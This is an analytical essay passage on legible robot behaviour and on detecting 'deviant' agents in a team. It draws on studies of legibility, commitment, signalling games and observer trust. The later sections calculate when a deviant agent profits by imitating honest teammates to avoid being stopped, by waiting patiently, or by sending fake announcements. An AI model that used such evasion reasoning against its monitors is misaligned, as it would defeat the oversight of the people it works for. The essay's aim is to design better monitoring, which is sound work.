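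At the most legible setting, the paths were about as clear as those from an earlier system that produces only legible motion, and the simulated robot always reached its target. But a rank only measures how clear a path is compared with other paths to the same targets. If two shelves are almost side by side, even the top-ranked path may leave an observer unsure for a long time. A norm requiring a setting of at least 0.8 would therefore result in different degrees of clarity in different places. Requiring a fixed probability, such as 90% on the true goal by the halfway point, would set the same standard everywhere, although some layouts might make it impossible to meet.

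All these methods help an observer tell goals apart, and the goals are usually destinations. They don't cover a deviant that goes to the right shelf to damage the box there. Persiani and Hellström define legibility more broadly in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022), calling a policy legible if an observer can distinguish it from a set of other policies. Under this definition, an observer could compare a policy for collecting the box with one for damaging it, provided someone had thought to include the second in the set and the two differ in some visible action.

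### Scoring a single action

Whole paths are awkward to score when a robot has to respond to someone else at every moment. This is the situation in *shared autonomy*, where a person with a motor impairment steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot guesses what the person wants and helps. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, gave the robot a legibility score that it can compute for each action, many times a second:

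score = log P(action | inferred goal) − log P(action | most confusable other goal)

The robot chooses the action that maximises task performance plus λ times this score, so a larger λ gives clarity more weight. The probabilities come from a model of a person who prefers efficient actions but sometimes chooses less efficient ones.

At the warehouse junction, the same type of model with β = 0.5 predicts that a robot bound for the bay would go left 27% of the time, and a robot bound for the vault 5% of the time. The score is 1.74 for the left corridor and −0.26 for the middle one. A negative score means the action is more typical of the other goal. Since the left corridor takes two more steps and scores 2 points higher, a robot would choose it only if λ were above 1.

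In a simulation with 20 people, two targets lay in almost the same direction. The researchers stopped each trial halfway and asked the person which target the robot had inferred. People answered correctly in 54% of trials, little better than guessing, when the robot ignored legibility, and in 96% when λ was 5. Doubling λ raised accuracy only to 99%, and some people found the robot too assertive.

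Another 15 people used a real arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible assistance they pushed the joystick 27% less, though the task took 12% longer. The robot in these studies was an honest assistant, and the researchers did not test one that was confident but wrong. They warn that legible, forceful assistance might then make the robot's mistaken belief more noticeable and harder for the person to ignore.

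The score is closely related to the likelihood ratio an observer would use to look for deviants. If the vault is the only other goal, reversing the sign of the score and undoing the logarithm gives that ratio. For the middle corridor, the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.73 = 1.3, which is weak evidence that the robot is heading for the vault.

That ratio assumes that honest robots mostly choose the efficient route. Once they follow the norm, they take the middle corridor on only 5% of their trips. If another robot still takes it 95% of the time, as the model predicts, the ratio for that choice is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. An observer who reused the robots' own scoring formula would miss most of this evidence.

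## Can an agent show what it will not do?

The methods in the last section help an observer work out where an agent is going. But someone guarding a safe may not care which floor a robot intends to clean, as long as it leaves the safe alone. The guard may also lack a complete list of the robot's possible goals, and methods that compare goals work poorly if the true one is missing from the list.

People walking past a robot care about more than its destination. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot*, had 45 people walk back and forth along a narrow hallway while an honest robot came the other way. On a nine-point scale, people rated the robot's competence at 4.62 when it made its destination clear, and at about 5.7 when it signalled on which side it would pass and adapted this to their movements. Signalling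 a side chosen in advance did not significantly improve the rating, so the adapting mattered too.

*Planning for Signaling in Low-Trust Environments* (Rani, Caglar and Sreedharan, 2026) considers observers who fear harm. In its main example, a building owner keeps valuables in a safe and worries that the cleaning robot will steal them for its programmers. The robot can do little to calm a suspicious owner by explaining that it means no harm, so it needs to act in a way that would not suit a thief.

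### Contracts and the contract-breaker

A *normative contract* is an action in a given state that the observer expects the agent never to take, such as a robot opening a safe while standing in front of it. These contracts are easier to check than goals, since a camera pointed at the safe can record whether the robot opened it. The game-theory paper *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) describes a commitment against particular actions as perhaps the simplest kind that others can verify afterwards. The owner also wants evidence beforehand, because the valuables may already be gone by the time anyone checks.

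For this, Rani and colleagues adapt a definition of trust from Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*. There, a person's trust rises with the probability they give to the agent keeping a particular contract. The person doesn't know how the agent makes its decisions, so they average over the possibilities. The planning version measures mistrust instead:

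mistrust in a contract = sum over policies of P(agent breaks the contract | policy) × P(policy)

The researchers treat all policies as equally likely at first, though an observer with better information could use other probabilities. They call a policy a *signalling policy* if watching it lowers total mistrust on average. A robot could do this by standing still, so they also require the robot to get some work done.

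To decide which actions look suspicious, they imagine an agent that moves through the same building but earns a reward only for breaking contracts. They call its decision problem the *norm-violating MDP*, where "norm" means the contracts, not a legibility norm. This agent assigns a value to every action the real robot could take. Walking towards the safe has a higher value than walking away because it brings the theft closer. An action has a value of zero only if the agent can never break a contract after taking it.

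### Shutting the door

In *preemptive commitment*, the robot moves as early as it can to a state from which it can no longer break any contract. The cleaning robot permanently shuts the door to the room with the safe. Rani and colleagues compare this to a person who gives up a weapon or lies on the ground when a police officer tells them to.

The researchers produce this behaviour by changing the robot's reward. The robot receives a large penalty instead of its normal reward for any action that leaves a contract open to violation. Once it takes an action that the contract-breaker values at zero, normal rewards apply. The robot therefore has no reason to start cleaning first and shut the door later. They set the penalty high enough that, if the robot has any way to commit, the best policy includes some chance of doing so.

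A robot cannot commit in an environment where it can get from every state to every other state, because it can always go back and break the contract. An open warehouse floor with no doors is an example. The planner can detect such cases because the best policy it finds is worth no more than incurring the penalty forever.

A robot in such a place might still give itself a strong incentive to avoid a violation instead of making the violation impossible. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws the same distinction between "soft" commitments, which change an agent's incentives, and "hard" ones, which remove options, as an invading army does when it burns its boats. Rani and colleagues leave the soft version for later work because how strong the incentive must be depends on the risk the user will accept.

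### Keeping away

In *legible avoidance*, the robot keeps its options but chooses actions that would be of little use to a contract-breaker. The cleaning robot moves away from the door early and takes a longer route to the floor it has to clean. The planner looks for the policy that

minimises the sum, over all states, of the contract-breaker's value for the chosen action

subject to: expected task reward ≥ ℓ

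The threshold ℓ is the minimum work the designer will accept. The robot's own goal appears only in this constraint, so the observer doesn't need to know or guess it. A robot that signals its goal might take a different path, since the route that shows its destination most clearly could run close to the safe.

The warehouse junction from earlier shows how the threshold works. Suppose a contract forbids entering the vault. An honest robot earns 10 points for reaching bay A, and a contract-breaker earns 10 for entering the vault. Each step before the reward multiplies its value by 0.9. The invented distances are the same as in the last section.

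| Route | Steps to bay A | Value for the honest task | Steps to the vault | Value to the contract-breaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle corridor | 10 | 3.49 | 10 | 3.49 |
| Left corridor | 12 | 2.82 | 16 | 1.85 |
| Loading dock | 30 | 0.42 | 40 | 0.15 |

If ℓ is zero, the robot goes by the loading dock, which is the route least useful to a contract-breaker but a bad one for the job. With ℓ at 2.5, the dock no longer qualifies, and the robot takes the left corridor. This avoids the problem with the legible reward in *Guess what I'm doing*, which put no limit on detours. But with ℓ at 3, only the middle corridor remains, and the observer learns nothing about the robot's intentions from its choice.

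Rani and colleagues prove that legible avoidance lowers mistrust for at least one value of ℓ, but their proof sets ℓ to zero. It therefore doesn't show that the result holds for a robot that also has to do useful work. A team would have to test whether its own threshold allows enough avoidance.

### Time to compute

The researchers timed both methods on four kinds of grid world, each in a small and a large version. In two kinds, the robot could make a commitment by permanently shutting a door. The other two kinds allowed no commitment.

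Commitment took under 50 milliseconds on every grid, about the same as finding the most efficient policy. Legible avoidance took between 0.14 and 24.4 seconds because the planner has to evaluate each policy in two ways at once, by its value to the contract-breaker at each step and by the task reward it earns over the whole journey. Ensuring that both evaluations concern the same policy requires a yes-or-no variable for every action in every state, which makes the problem much harder to solve.

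Larger grids did not always take longer. The slowest case was a 6×6 grid with the threshold ℓ at 4, while a 10×10 grid of the same kind and threshold took 0.17 seconds. So a team could not easily predict the delay from the size of its building.

All 120 runs found an optimal solution, and a robot can reuse its policy as long as the map, the task and the contracts stay the same. A 24-second delay before a shift would hardly matter, but it would matter more if someone closed an aisle while robots were moving, because the new contract would require a new plan. These grids also had at most 112 squares, far fewer than a real warehouse would need.

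### How people judged the robots

Rani and colleagues then recruited 30 people online and asked each to act as the caretaker of several workspaces that contained a valuable item. The researchers told participants that an unknown person had sent a robot there and that its intent was unknown. Participants watched a simulation and could stop the robot if they thought it might harm the item.

Each person saw an efficient robot, a robot that committed and a robot that avoided the item. The three robots had different jobs (cleaning, delivering and collecting), and the researchers varied which job went with which behaviour. After each simulation, people answered questions on a scale from 1 to 7.

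| Measure | Efficient | Commitment | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot was trying to harm the item | 2.40 | 2.47 | 1.40 |
| Robot was hiding its intentions | 2.20 | 2.30 | 1.60 |
| Behaviour was predictable from moment to moment | 5.03 | 5.00 | 5.57 |
| Robot could be relied on to do its job | 5.37 | 4.90 | 5.73 |
| Overall trust | 4.70 | 4.43 | 4.93 |
| People who stopped the robot | 4 (13.33%) | 8 (26.67%) | 2 (6.67%) |

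People were significantly less likely to suspect the avoiding robot than either of the others of trying to harm the item or hiding its intentions. They also found its behaviour significantly more predictable. They rated it as significantly more reliable than the committing robot, but not the efficient one. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the three, although the researchers had expected both kinds of signal to raise it.

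Rani and colleagues also tested whether people could predict the robot's next action. They write that avoidance did significantly better than both other behaviours, but their statistics support this only for the comparison with commitment.

The paper reports no significance test for the number of people who stopped each robot. Because the counts were only two, four and eight, the differences could be partly chance. But the order matches the answers about harm. People were most suspicious of the committing robot and stopped it most often.

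Every robot had a permitted goal, so all 14 stops were false alarms. The researchers had predicted that people would seldom intervene before a robot did something damaging, and they count the low number of stops as support. But since no robot damaged anything, the study can't show whether people would have stopped a harmful one in time. It also used simple simulations with little at stake, and people might intervene sooner if a mistake could be catastrophic.

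### Why commitment looked worse

Once the door is permanently shut, the robot cannot reach the valuables, whatever its goal. People nevertheless suspected the avoiding robot less, though it could still turn round and go for them.

The likely reason is that the committing robot first had to approach the valuables. Rani and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. A robot going to shut the door looks much like one going to the safe until the door closes.

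Suppose, with invented numbers, that one robot in 20 is a deviant trying to steal the valuables. These deviants approach the door 90% of the time, while honest robots, which rarely have business there, approach it 10% of the time. An approach therefore has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises an observer's suspicion from 5% to 32%. If the robot then shuts the door from the outside, suspicion that it is after these valuables falls to almost nothing, because a thief would not lock itself out. An observer who stops the robot at 32% will not see whether it would have shut the door.

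A legibility norm could remove much of this problem. If the team requires robots to shut the door at the start of a shift and the observer knows it, honest robots approach the door about as often as deviants do, so approaching it no longer raises suspicion. The observer can wait to see what the robot does there. If honest robots shut the door on 95% of the occasions when they could, and thieves never do, a thief is 20 times as likely as an honest robot to leave it open when it could have shut it. Seeing a robot do this would raise the observer's probability that it is a thief from 5% to 51%. The people in the study had no such norm.

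The team could also put the switch somewhere else. If the robot could lock the door from its charging station, it would never have to go near the safe. Commitment might then look as harmless as avoidance, but nobody has tested this.

Zahedi and colleagues call a person's trust appropriate if the probability the person assigns to the agent keeping a contract equals the actual probability. After the door shuts, the appropriate level of mistrust in that contract is zero. The avoiding robot in this study deserved the same confidence only because it was honest. If it had been a deviant waiting for a better moment, its low suspicion score would have been a dangerous mistake.

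### What a patient deviant can copy

A deviant can avoid the safe while someone is watching and go back later. The sooner it wants to break the contract, the more value it loses by waiting. In the table for the warehouse junction, going left instead of through the middle reduces the contract-breaker's value from 3.49 to 1.85, a loss of 47%, if rewards lose a tenth of their value at each step. If they lose only a hundredth, the value falls from 9.04 to 8.51, a loss of 6%. A patient deviant gives up little by going left, so the observer learns little from seeing a robot do it, but a permanently locked vault is worth nothing to a deviant, however patient it is.

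Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, reach a similar conclusion about states. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to make a sacrifice now that it cannot recover, whatever happens later. They argue that an aggressive state would make the same sacrifice, because it has even more to gain from being left alone until it is strong enough to act. When a robot takes a longer corridor to make its avoidance legible, the extra steps are a sacrifice of this kind, because it cannot recover them by staying honest.

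In principle, a more promising option is an action that makes the feared behaviour extremely difficult or impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. Such a guarantee also helps with another problem they raise, that a state's intentions can change. If an attacker took over an honest robot halfway through its shift, the robot's careful detours that morning would no longer be evidence of how it will behave, but the door it had shut would still protect the valuables.

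The observer still has to be sure that the option is gone. Patell and Guest point out that this is hard for AI systems, since rivals would need to know that the systems they can see are harmless and that no hidden ones exist. In the building, the owner has to know that the door will stay shut and that there is no other way in. The planner's guarantee holds only for the map it was given. If the map leaves out a window, or a second robot that can open the door from the inside, the contract-breaker's true value is not zero.

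A door that stays shut for good also makes it harder for a team to identify deviants. The first robot to shut it protects the valuables from every robot in the building, but the others then can't show whether they would have done the same. To learn about each member, the team needs commitments that bind only the robot that makes them. For example, each robot could hand in its vault key at the start of a shift, provided it can't get another.

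The ability to make credible commitments also carries risks, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls it "dual-use". A robot that can permanently lock a door to protect a safe can also lock honest teammates out of a room they need.

Both strategies also depend on someone having written the right contracts. The observer has to list the harm, though not the robot's true goal. If the only contract concerns the safe, a deviant that wants to damage the boxes in another room can shut the door to the valuables without hindering its plan. The owner could then rightly stop worrying about the safe, but still wouldn't know whether the robot meant to damage the boxes.

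## What does legible behaviour cost?

A legibility norm can slow honest members' work, limit their freedom to adapt their routes, let opponents learn from what members show, and require effort from the observer who reads it. A *legibility tax* is the task performance that a team gives up to make behaviour easier to check. The term also covers the accuracy language models lose when they write solutions that are easier to check.

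### Longer trips

In the corridor example, the middle route takes 10 steps and the left one 12. The norm cuts honest robots' use of the middle route from 80% of trips to 5%, so their average trip is

without the norm: 0.80 × 10 + 0.20 × 12 = 10.4 steps

with the norm: 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 12 = 11.9 steps

The norm makes the average honest trip about 14% (1.5 steps) longer. This is close to the 12% extra time that Liu and colleagues measured when a real robot arm assisted people legibly.

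Every honest robot takes extra steps to be legible, though the team may have few deviants to catch. In 2,000 trips, honest robots make 1,900 and take 2,850 extra steps in total. If the observer stops every robot in the middle corridor, it catches 90 deviants, or one for about every 32 extra steps. The number of extra steps per deviant caught rises steeply when deviants are rarer.

| Share of robots that are deviants | Extra honest steps per deviant caught | Honest robots stopped per deviant caught |
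|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15 | 0.5 |
| 1 in 20 | 32 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 200 | 332 | 11 |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3,332 | 111 |

With one deviant in 200, the extra walking for each deviant caught equals about 32 ordinary trips. That may be worthwhile to protect a vault but not a box of screws. The figures also depend on deviants ignoring the norm. If half of those that would have used the middle corridor went left instead, the extra walking per deviant caught would double. If all of them went left, honest robots would still walk the extra distance, but the observer would catch nobody.

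The norm looks more worthwhile for a team that would otherwise stop every robot in the middle corridor. It adds 2,850 steps but reduces the number of honest robots stopped from 1,520 to 95, which is two extra steps for each stop avoided. If a stop delays a robot by more than two steps, the norm saves time overall, no matter how rare deviants are.

A team can also limit the norm to times when it matters. If the vault holds valuables on one day in five and the norm applies only then, the average number of extra steps per trip falls to 0.3. Legible behaviour may even save time in teams whose members depend on one another, as Faria and colleagues found with legible leaders.

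### Lost flexibility

The norm also concentrates traffic in the left corridor, which now carries 1,815 of the 2,000 trips, compared with 390 before. If crowding adds one step to each trip through that corridor, the average honest trip takes 12.85 steps, 24% longer than without the norm. Robots could avoid the crowd by using the middle corridor, but then they would look like deviants.

Moving legibly can also reduce safety margins. Dragan and Srinivasa computed a path towards one of two goals in a scene with an obstacle. To make the goal clear, their method moved the path much closer to the obstacle than an observer would expect. Robots that must keep a safe distance from people and shelves have less room to signal their goals this way.

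A robot that has made its goal clear is also harder to redirect. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) points out that motion can reveal a goal and still be unpredictable, for example if the robot abruptly changes its plan. Hesitation is also ambiguous, because a robot may pause out of caution, to let someone by, to replan, or because something has failed.

Suppose an honest robot swings wide towards bay A and then receives an order to go elsewhere. To an observer who hasn't seen the order, the robot looks like a deviant whose first movement was a feint. The team can avoid this by sending every change of orders to the observer, or by making robots finish any trip they have signalled, even if it has become pointless.

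### How much exaggeration observers will follow

Persiani and Hellström, citing earlier work on planning, report that an agent can make its behaviour as legible as it likes if it accepts a high enough cost, so it almost always has to balance legibility against cost. This applies to legibility as measured by a formula, which can keep rising long after human observers have stopped benefiting.

Dragan and Srinivasa looked for the point where this happens. They defined the cost of a path as half its squared speed, summed over the whole movement, so a straight path at constant speed has the lowest cost. They then computed the most legible path whose cost stayed below a limit, β. They call the range within this limit a *trust region* because they trust their model of the observer only there.

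Their experiment used a dot moving towards one of two goals. They tested the straight path, labelled β = 0, and six paths with limits that doubled from 10 to 320. Each participant watched one path in a slow 28-second video and stopped it once they felt confident about the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and earlier correct answers scored more. The researchers recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses.

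Every path with β of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one. The average score was highest at β = 40 and did not fall significantly even at 320, though the researchers had expected it to drop at the largest values. The distribution of answers suggested that the score stayed high because people shown very exaggerated paths either guessed almost at once or waited until the end, so the score could not measure whether the middle of the movement had confused them.

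In a follow-up study, 90 people saw the first half of a path with β at 0, 40 or 320. They guessed the goal, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and said how strongly they believed that the dot was going to neither goal. Their confidence, which the researchers counted against them when they were wrong, was higher at 40 than at 320. (The paper prints p = 0.45 for this comparison, but the test statistic beside it, t(57) = 2.43, corresponds to about 0.02, so the printed value is probably a mistake.) Belief in "neither goal" was significantly stronger at 320 than at 40, and this result was much clearer.

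A team therefore wastes effort by exaggerating past the point where it helps observers, and going much further may make honest members look suspicious. An observer who thinks a robot is pursuing neither permitted goal has reason to wonder whether it is pursuing a forbidden one. The value of 40 comes from one scene with one dot and two goals, so each team would have to find its own limit.

Two later studies support parts of this result. In an office-robot test by Sreedharan and colleagues, an exaggerated path also made people rule out both listed goals. In a simulation by Liu and colleagues, doubling the weight on legibility brought little extra accuracy.

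Wallkotter and colleagues tested whether the formulas match people's judgments. They hand-designed eight movements for a real robot arm and showed 640 people videos that stopped a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, or at the end. They then compared people's guesses about the target with ten legibility scores from earlier papers. The strength of the correlation was only about 0.5 for most scores.

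Their finding about viewing angle comes from a second test, in which 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. A straight path scored higher than the other path on Dragan and colleagues' measure of legibility, but people found it less legible. Neither test increased the exaggeration step by step, so they do not confirm or contradict the limit at 40. They do suggest that a team cannot find its limit from a formula alone and should test it on the people or programs that will be watching.

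Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, criticise earlier legibility methods for assuming an observer who sees everything, when real observers have one viewpoint that biases what they perceive. If two guards stand in different places, a swing that is obvious to one may be hardly visible to the other, so a robot that has to be clear to both may need a longer detour than it would for either alone.

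### What opponents learn

Anyone who can see a legible robot can learn where it is going, including people who want to intercept it. Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019), in *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, developed a way for an honest agent to inform a friend while keeping an enemy uncertain. They assume that both observers know the list of possible goals, and they count how many goals each still considers possible after the agent has finished:

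goal difference = (goals left for the enemy − goals left for the friend) ÷ (all possible goals − 1)

A score of 1 means the friend knows the goal and the enemy has ruled nothing out. The score is 0 if both are left with the same number of goals, and negative if the enemy has narrowed them down further than the friend.

In the paper's example, two factories, A and B, hold two packages each, and a truck has to deliver two of the four, so there are six possible pairs. The friend's barcode database identifies the factory each package came from, but not the individual package. All the packages look the same to the enemy.

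If the truck loads both packages from factory A, the friend can work out the pair, because A held only two. The enemy still considers all six pairs possible, so the score is (6 − 1) ÷ (6 − 1) = 1. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend still considers four pairs possible and the score falls to (6 − 4) ÷ (6 − 1) = 0.4.

This works only because the friend has the barcodes and the enemy does not. If both had them, they would always be left with the same pairs, and every plan would score 0. Kulkarni and colleagues note in a footnote that there is nothing to balance if the observers have the same sensors or if the agent doesn't know what sensors they have.

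Even when the friend and the enemy have different sensors, the agent may have to be less clear to its friend to hide more from its enemy. The researchers tested their methods on six kinds of simulated planning problem. In the three harder kinds, which had five possible goals each, the average score was between 0.24 and 0.36, meaning the enemy had only about one more possible goal to consider than the friend. A slower method scored higher on the easier problems but produced longer plans, and it could not run on the harder ones.

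Observers can also differ in where they are looking. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that gives each observer a field of view and a motive from −1 (hostile) to 1 (friendly). The robot makes its goal clear where friends can see it, and either stays out of enemies' view or misleads them by moving towards a decoy goal. Misleading an enemy in plain sight sometimes works better than staying hidden. Where friends' and enemies' fields of view overlap, the robot has to compromise. Under the paper's definition, any path's legibility and illegibility add up to 1, so if friends and enemies see the same path and reason in the same way, making it clearer to friends also makes it clearer to enemies.

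A deviant inside the team often uses the same cameras and maps as its honest teammates, and it knows the norm. When an honest robot makes its destination obvious to the observer, the deviant learns it too and can choose a moment when no teammate will be near the vault. The methods of Kulkarni and Yammanuru cannot prevent this, because they require the team to know which observer is the enemy. The team's only remedy is to give the guard a source of information that team members lack.

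### What observers gain for their effort

The honest robots' extra steps are wasted unless an observer watches the early part of a movement and acts on it. The study by Wang and colleagues, in which people corrected an arm that put shapes into holes, also compared three types of motion. Some people saw the arm take direct paths, others saw legible paths, and the rest saw it start towards holes that were not its target. The researchers expected people to correct a legible arm earlier and to judge more accurately whether it would fail.

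They found no evidence for either. People first corrected the competent arm after an average of 13.6 seconds when it moved legibly and 13.5 seconds when it moved directly. For the incompetent arm, the averages were 14.8 and 14.3 seconds. Most people also waited until the movement was nearly over. On average, 16% of the path remained when they corrected the competent legible arm, and less than 5% when they corrected the incompetent one.

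The arm that set off in the wrong direction behaved somewhat like a deviant making a feint, though it had no rival goal. Yet the type of motion had no significant effect on how well people predicted failures. Each combination of motion and competence had only 10 participants, so the study could have missed a real benefit. The result still gives a team reason to check whether its guards act on early signals. A program that updates its estimate at every step would not have to wait to use those signals.

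People who share control of a robot have a more immediate reason to use the signals. In the study by Liu and colleagues, the legible arm moved more slowly but its users had to steer less, so the people who bore the delay also got the benefit. Under a norm for finding deviants, honest robots lose time and the benefit goes to whoever owns the vault.

### Would a light or a message be cheaper?

A robot could take the short corridor and announce that it is going to bay A. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (Cohen, Bharath and colleagues, 2026) compared announcements with movement, using videos of a four-legged robot. Each of the 210 participants watched ten clips in which the robot turned, set off, passed a pedestrian or met one at a crossing. After each clip, they predicted the robot's next action from six options.

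| Signal | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | about 14% |
| Body movement, such as leaning or crouching | about 44% |
| Lights | about 58% |
| Spoken words | about 82% |
| Written words | about 88% |

Body movement helped a great deal, but it left people slightly less confident than no signal did (4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). Words raised confidence above 5.5. Differences in trust were not significant.

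The comparison probably makes words look more effective than they are. Cohen and colleagues enlarged the robot's display in every video, and they warn that online clips may overstate how well explicit signals work in person. They also did not optimise the movements for legibility, and they kept the robot's route the same within each scenario, so the study did not test detours like the one through the left corridor. In a real building, people may not hear the robot, read its language or stand where they can see the screen. Liu and colleagues add that separate displays need extra hardware and divide the attention of a person who is also steering. None of this matters much if the observer is a program that receives messages by radio.

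For honest robots, sending a message usually takes less time and energy than a detour, and it can also reveal less to opponents. Every robot nearby can see which corridor a teammate takes, but an encrypted message can go to the observer alone. The message would then give the observer the separate source of information that Kulkarni and colleagues' method requires.

But a message is also easier to fake. A deviant bound for the vault can announce bay A without taking any extra steps, so the announcement has a likelihood ratio close to 1. To send the same false signal by movement, the deviant has to take the left corridor, which makes its route to the vault 16 steps instead of 10. That is six extra steps, compared with two for an honest robot sending the signal truthfully.

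The observer can compare a message with what the robot does next, but in the middle corridor this comparison comes too late to help much. The announcement "bay A" fits the robot's path until the robot turns towards the vault.

People may also fail to react when a robot's words and movement don't match. In some of the clips by Cohen and colleagues, the robot displayed one intention while its body suggested another, such as when text announced a right turn but the robot leaned left. Viewers were no less confident than when they saw no signal, and their trust was only slightly lower. However, nobody had asked them to look for lies, and the robot was not a deviant. A program could flag every such mismatch, but it would find none if a deviant moved as announced until the last moment.

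## When can a deviant pass by imitation?

A deviant *imitates* when it acts as an honest teammate would in order to escape suspicion. In the corridor example, deviants have taken the middle corridor on 90% of their trips. Suppose they learn about the norm and start taking the left corridor 95% of the time, as honest robots do. The observer then can't use the route to tell them from honest robots, because deviants make 5% of the trips through each corridor (95 of 1,900 trips through the left one and 5 of 100 through the middle one). Whether deviants will imitate depends on what they lose and gain by it.

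### When a signal separates

In a *signalling game*, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver tries to learn it from what the sender does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) used such a game to show how an employer could infer workers' ability from their education, even if it taught them nothing useful for the job.

In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others produce 2, and the employer can't tell them apart. An amount y of education costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of education and 1 to everyone else, so workers get either exactly y* or none. They sort themselves if

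less productive workers stay out: 1 > 2 − y*, so y* > 1

more productive workers get the education: 2 − y*/2 > 1, so y* < 2

Any requirement between 1 and 2 produces a *separating equilibrium*, in which the two types act differently, the employer's beliefs turn out to be right, and nobody gains by changing what they do. A requirement of 1.9 sorts workers no better than one of 1.1, but it costs the productive workers more.

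If education cost both groups y, the first condition would still require y* to be above 1, but the second would require it to be below 1, so no value of y* could satisfy both. A signal of this kind therefore separates honest senders from dishonest ones only if it costs the dishonest ones more.

In a *pooling equilibrium*, both types act alike. Suppose half the workers produce 1 and half produce 2, and the employer assumes that anyone without the required education produces 1. If every worker gets the education, each earns the average output of 1.5, so each will pay up to 0.5 for it. This can happen even if education costs everyone the same, and the employer learns nothing from it. A legibility norm can end up like this, with every robot going left because the observer stops those that don't.

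A signal must be harder for deviants to send than for honest robots, but that is not always enough to tell them apart. Spence points out that if workers could get only one or three units of education, one unit would not distinguish the productive workers and three would not be worth it for them. Similarly, a warehouse has only a few corridors, so the available detours may be too short to deter deviants or too long for honest robots.

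*Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) describes another way to separate types. Two senders may find a signal equally burdensome but expect different benefits from it, for example because only one of them wants a long working relationship. In the warehouse, this difference can favour the deviant, because an honest robot that avoids a stop is spared a short delay, while a deviant that avoids one gets into the vault.

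### The price of the left corridor

Suppose the vault is worth 10 to a deviant that reaches it through the middle corridor, and a stop costs the deviant 5. The observer stops half the robots in the middle corridor and 2% of those in the left one. Going left takes longer, so only a share s of the vault's value survives the detour, perhaps because someone may move the valuables in the meantime. The deviant can expect

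middle corridor: 0.50 × 10 − 0.50 × 5 = 2.5

left corridor: 0.98 × 10s − 0.02 × 5 = 9.8s − 0.1

Imitation pays if

9.8s − 0.1 > 2.5

s > 2.6 ÷ 9.8 = 0.265

So the deviant should imitate if more than about 27% of the attack's value remains after the six extra steps. If the value falls by 10% at each step, as in the earlier example, 53% remains, and going left is worth 5.1, about twice as much as going through the middle. The deviant would prefer the middle corridor only if the value fell by more than about 20% at each step.

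The norm makes this deviant take three times as many extra steps as an honest robot, but it doesn't distinguish the two. A stricter observer can make the problem worse.

| Observer's policy | Share of the value that must survive for imitation to pay |
|---|---|
| Stop 20% in the middle corridor and 2% in the left | 72% |
| Stop 50% in the middle corridor and 2% in the left | 27% |
| The same, but a stop costs the deviant 10 | 2% |
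| Stop 50% in the middle corridor and 20% in the left | 44% |

When 53% of the value survives, deviants keep using the middle corridor as long as the observer stops fewer than about a third of the robots there. Stopping 32% of them catches 32% of the deviants, but stopping half drives the deviants into the left corridor, where the observer catches 2%. This assumes that deviants know the rates and choose the better route. Those that have to guess might choose differently.

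Stopping more robots in the left corridor makes imitation less attractive, but it also stops more honest robots, since nearly all of them go left. Raising the stop rate from 2% to 20% would increase the number of honest robots stopped there from about 36 to 361 in 2,000 trips, and a deviant that kept 53% of the value would still go left.

A longer detour works better against an impatient deviant. If the norm required the route by the loading dock, the deviant would walk 30 more steps than through the middle corridor and keep only 4% of the prize's value. But the norm would also lengthen an honest trip from 10 steps to 30. A patient deviant, whose prize loses only 1% of its value per step, would keep 74% and could still profit from imitation.

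### When signals become cheap

A signal can also become easier to produce after a team has come to rely on it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo study *mental proofs*, actions people take to certify something about their minds that others can't observe. A careful apology, for instance, shows that the writer has understood the harm and cares enough to think about it. They argue that AI weakens such proofs by making it easy to produce what once took mental effort.

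How much a signal weakens depends on how the costs change. Suppose an employer in Spence's example requires 1.5 units of education, and AI halves the cost for everyone. A less productive worker who gets the education now nets 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, more than the 1 available without it, so the requirement no longer separates the two groups. The employer could separate them again by requiring between 2 and 4 units. If AI instead let both groups get education at the same cost, no requirement would separate them.

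Wojtowicz and DeDeo cite an experiment in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less likely to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI tools. Light use, such as correcting spelling, did no harm. Wojtowicz and DeDeo suggest people could protect mental proofs by clearly marking each message as written with or without AI.

A team of AI agents would get little help from such a label. If the team lets a robot use the middle corridor when it sends a convincing reason, an honest robot can report what happened, while a deviant has to invent a story that fits the map and the other robots' reports. If both can use a capable language model, inventing the story may take almost as little effort as telling the true one. Better software won't shorten the left corridor, so it reduces the effort of taking the detour less than the effort of giving an explanation.

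### Does a perfect imitator do any harm?

If a deviant does exactly what an honest teammate would do, the team gets the same work from it. So one might argue that a norm succeeds even when it exposes no deviants, because it forces them to behave well.

This reply is sound if the harm comes from many small acts. Suppose a deviant wants to damage one box on every trip, but has to leave the boxes alone on nine trips out of ten to escape suspicion. The norm then prevents 90% of the damage, although the observer still can't tell which robot is responsible.

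The reply fails when one late act does the damage. A deviant could make 99 ordinary deliveries and enter the vault on its hundredth trip. Imitation would delay the loss of the vault's contents without reducing it. If each delivery is worth 1 to the team and the contents are worth 500, the team ends up 401 worse off.

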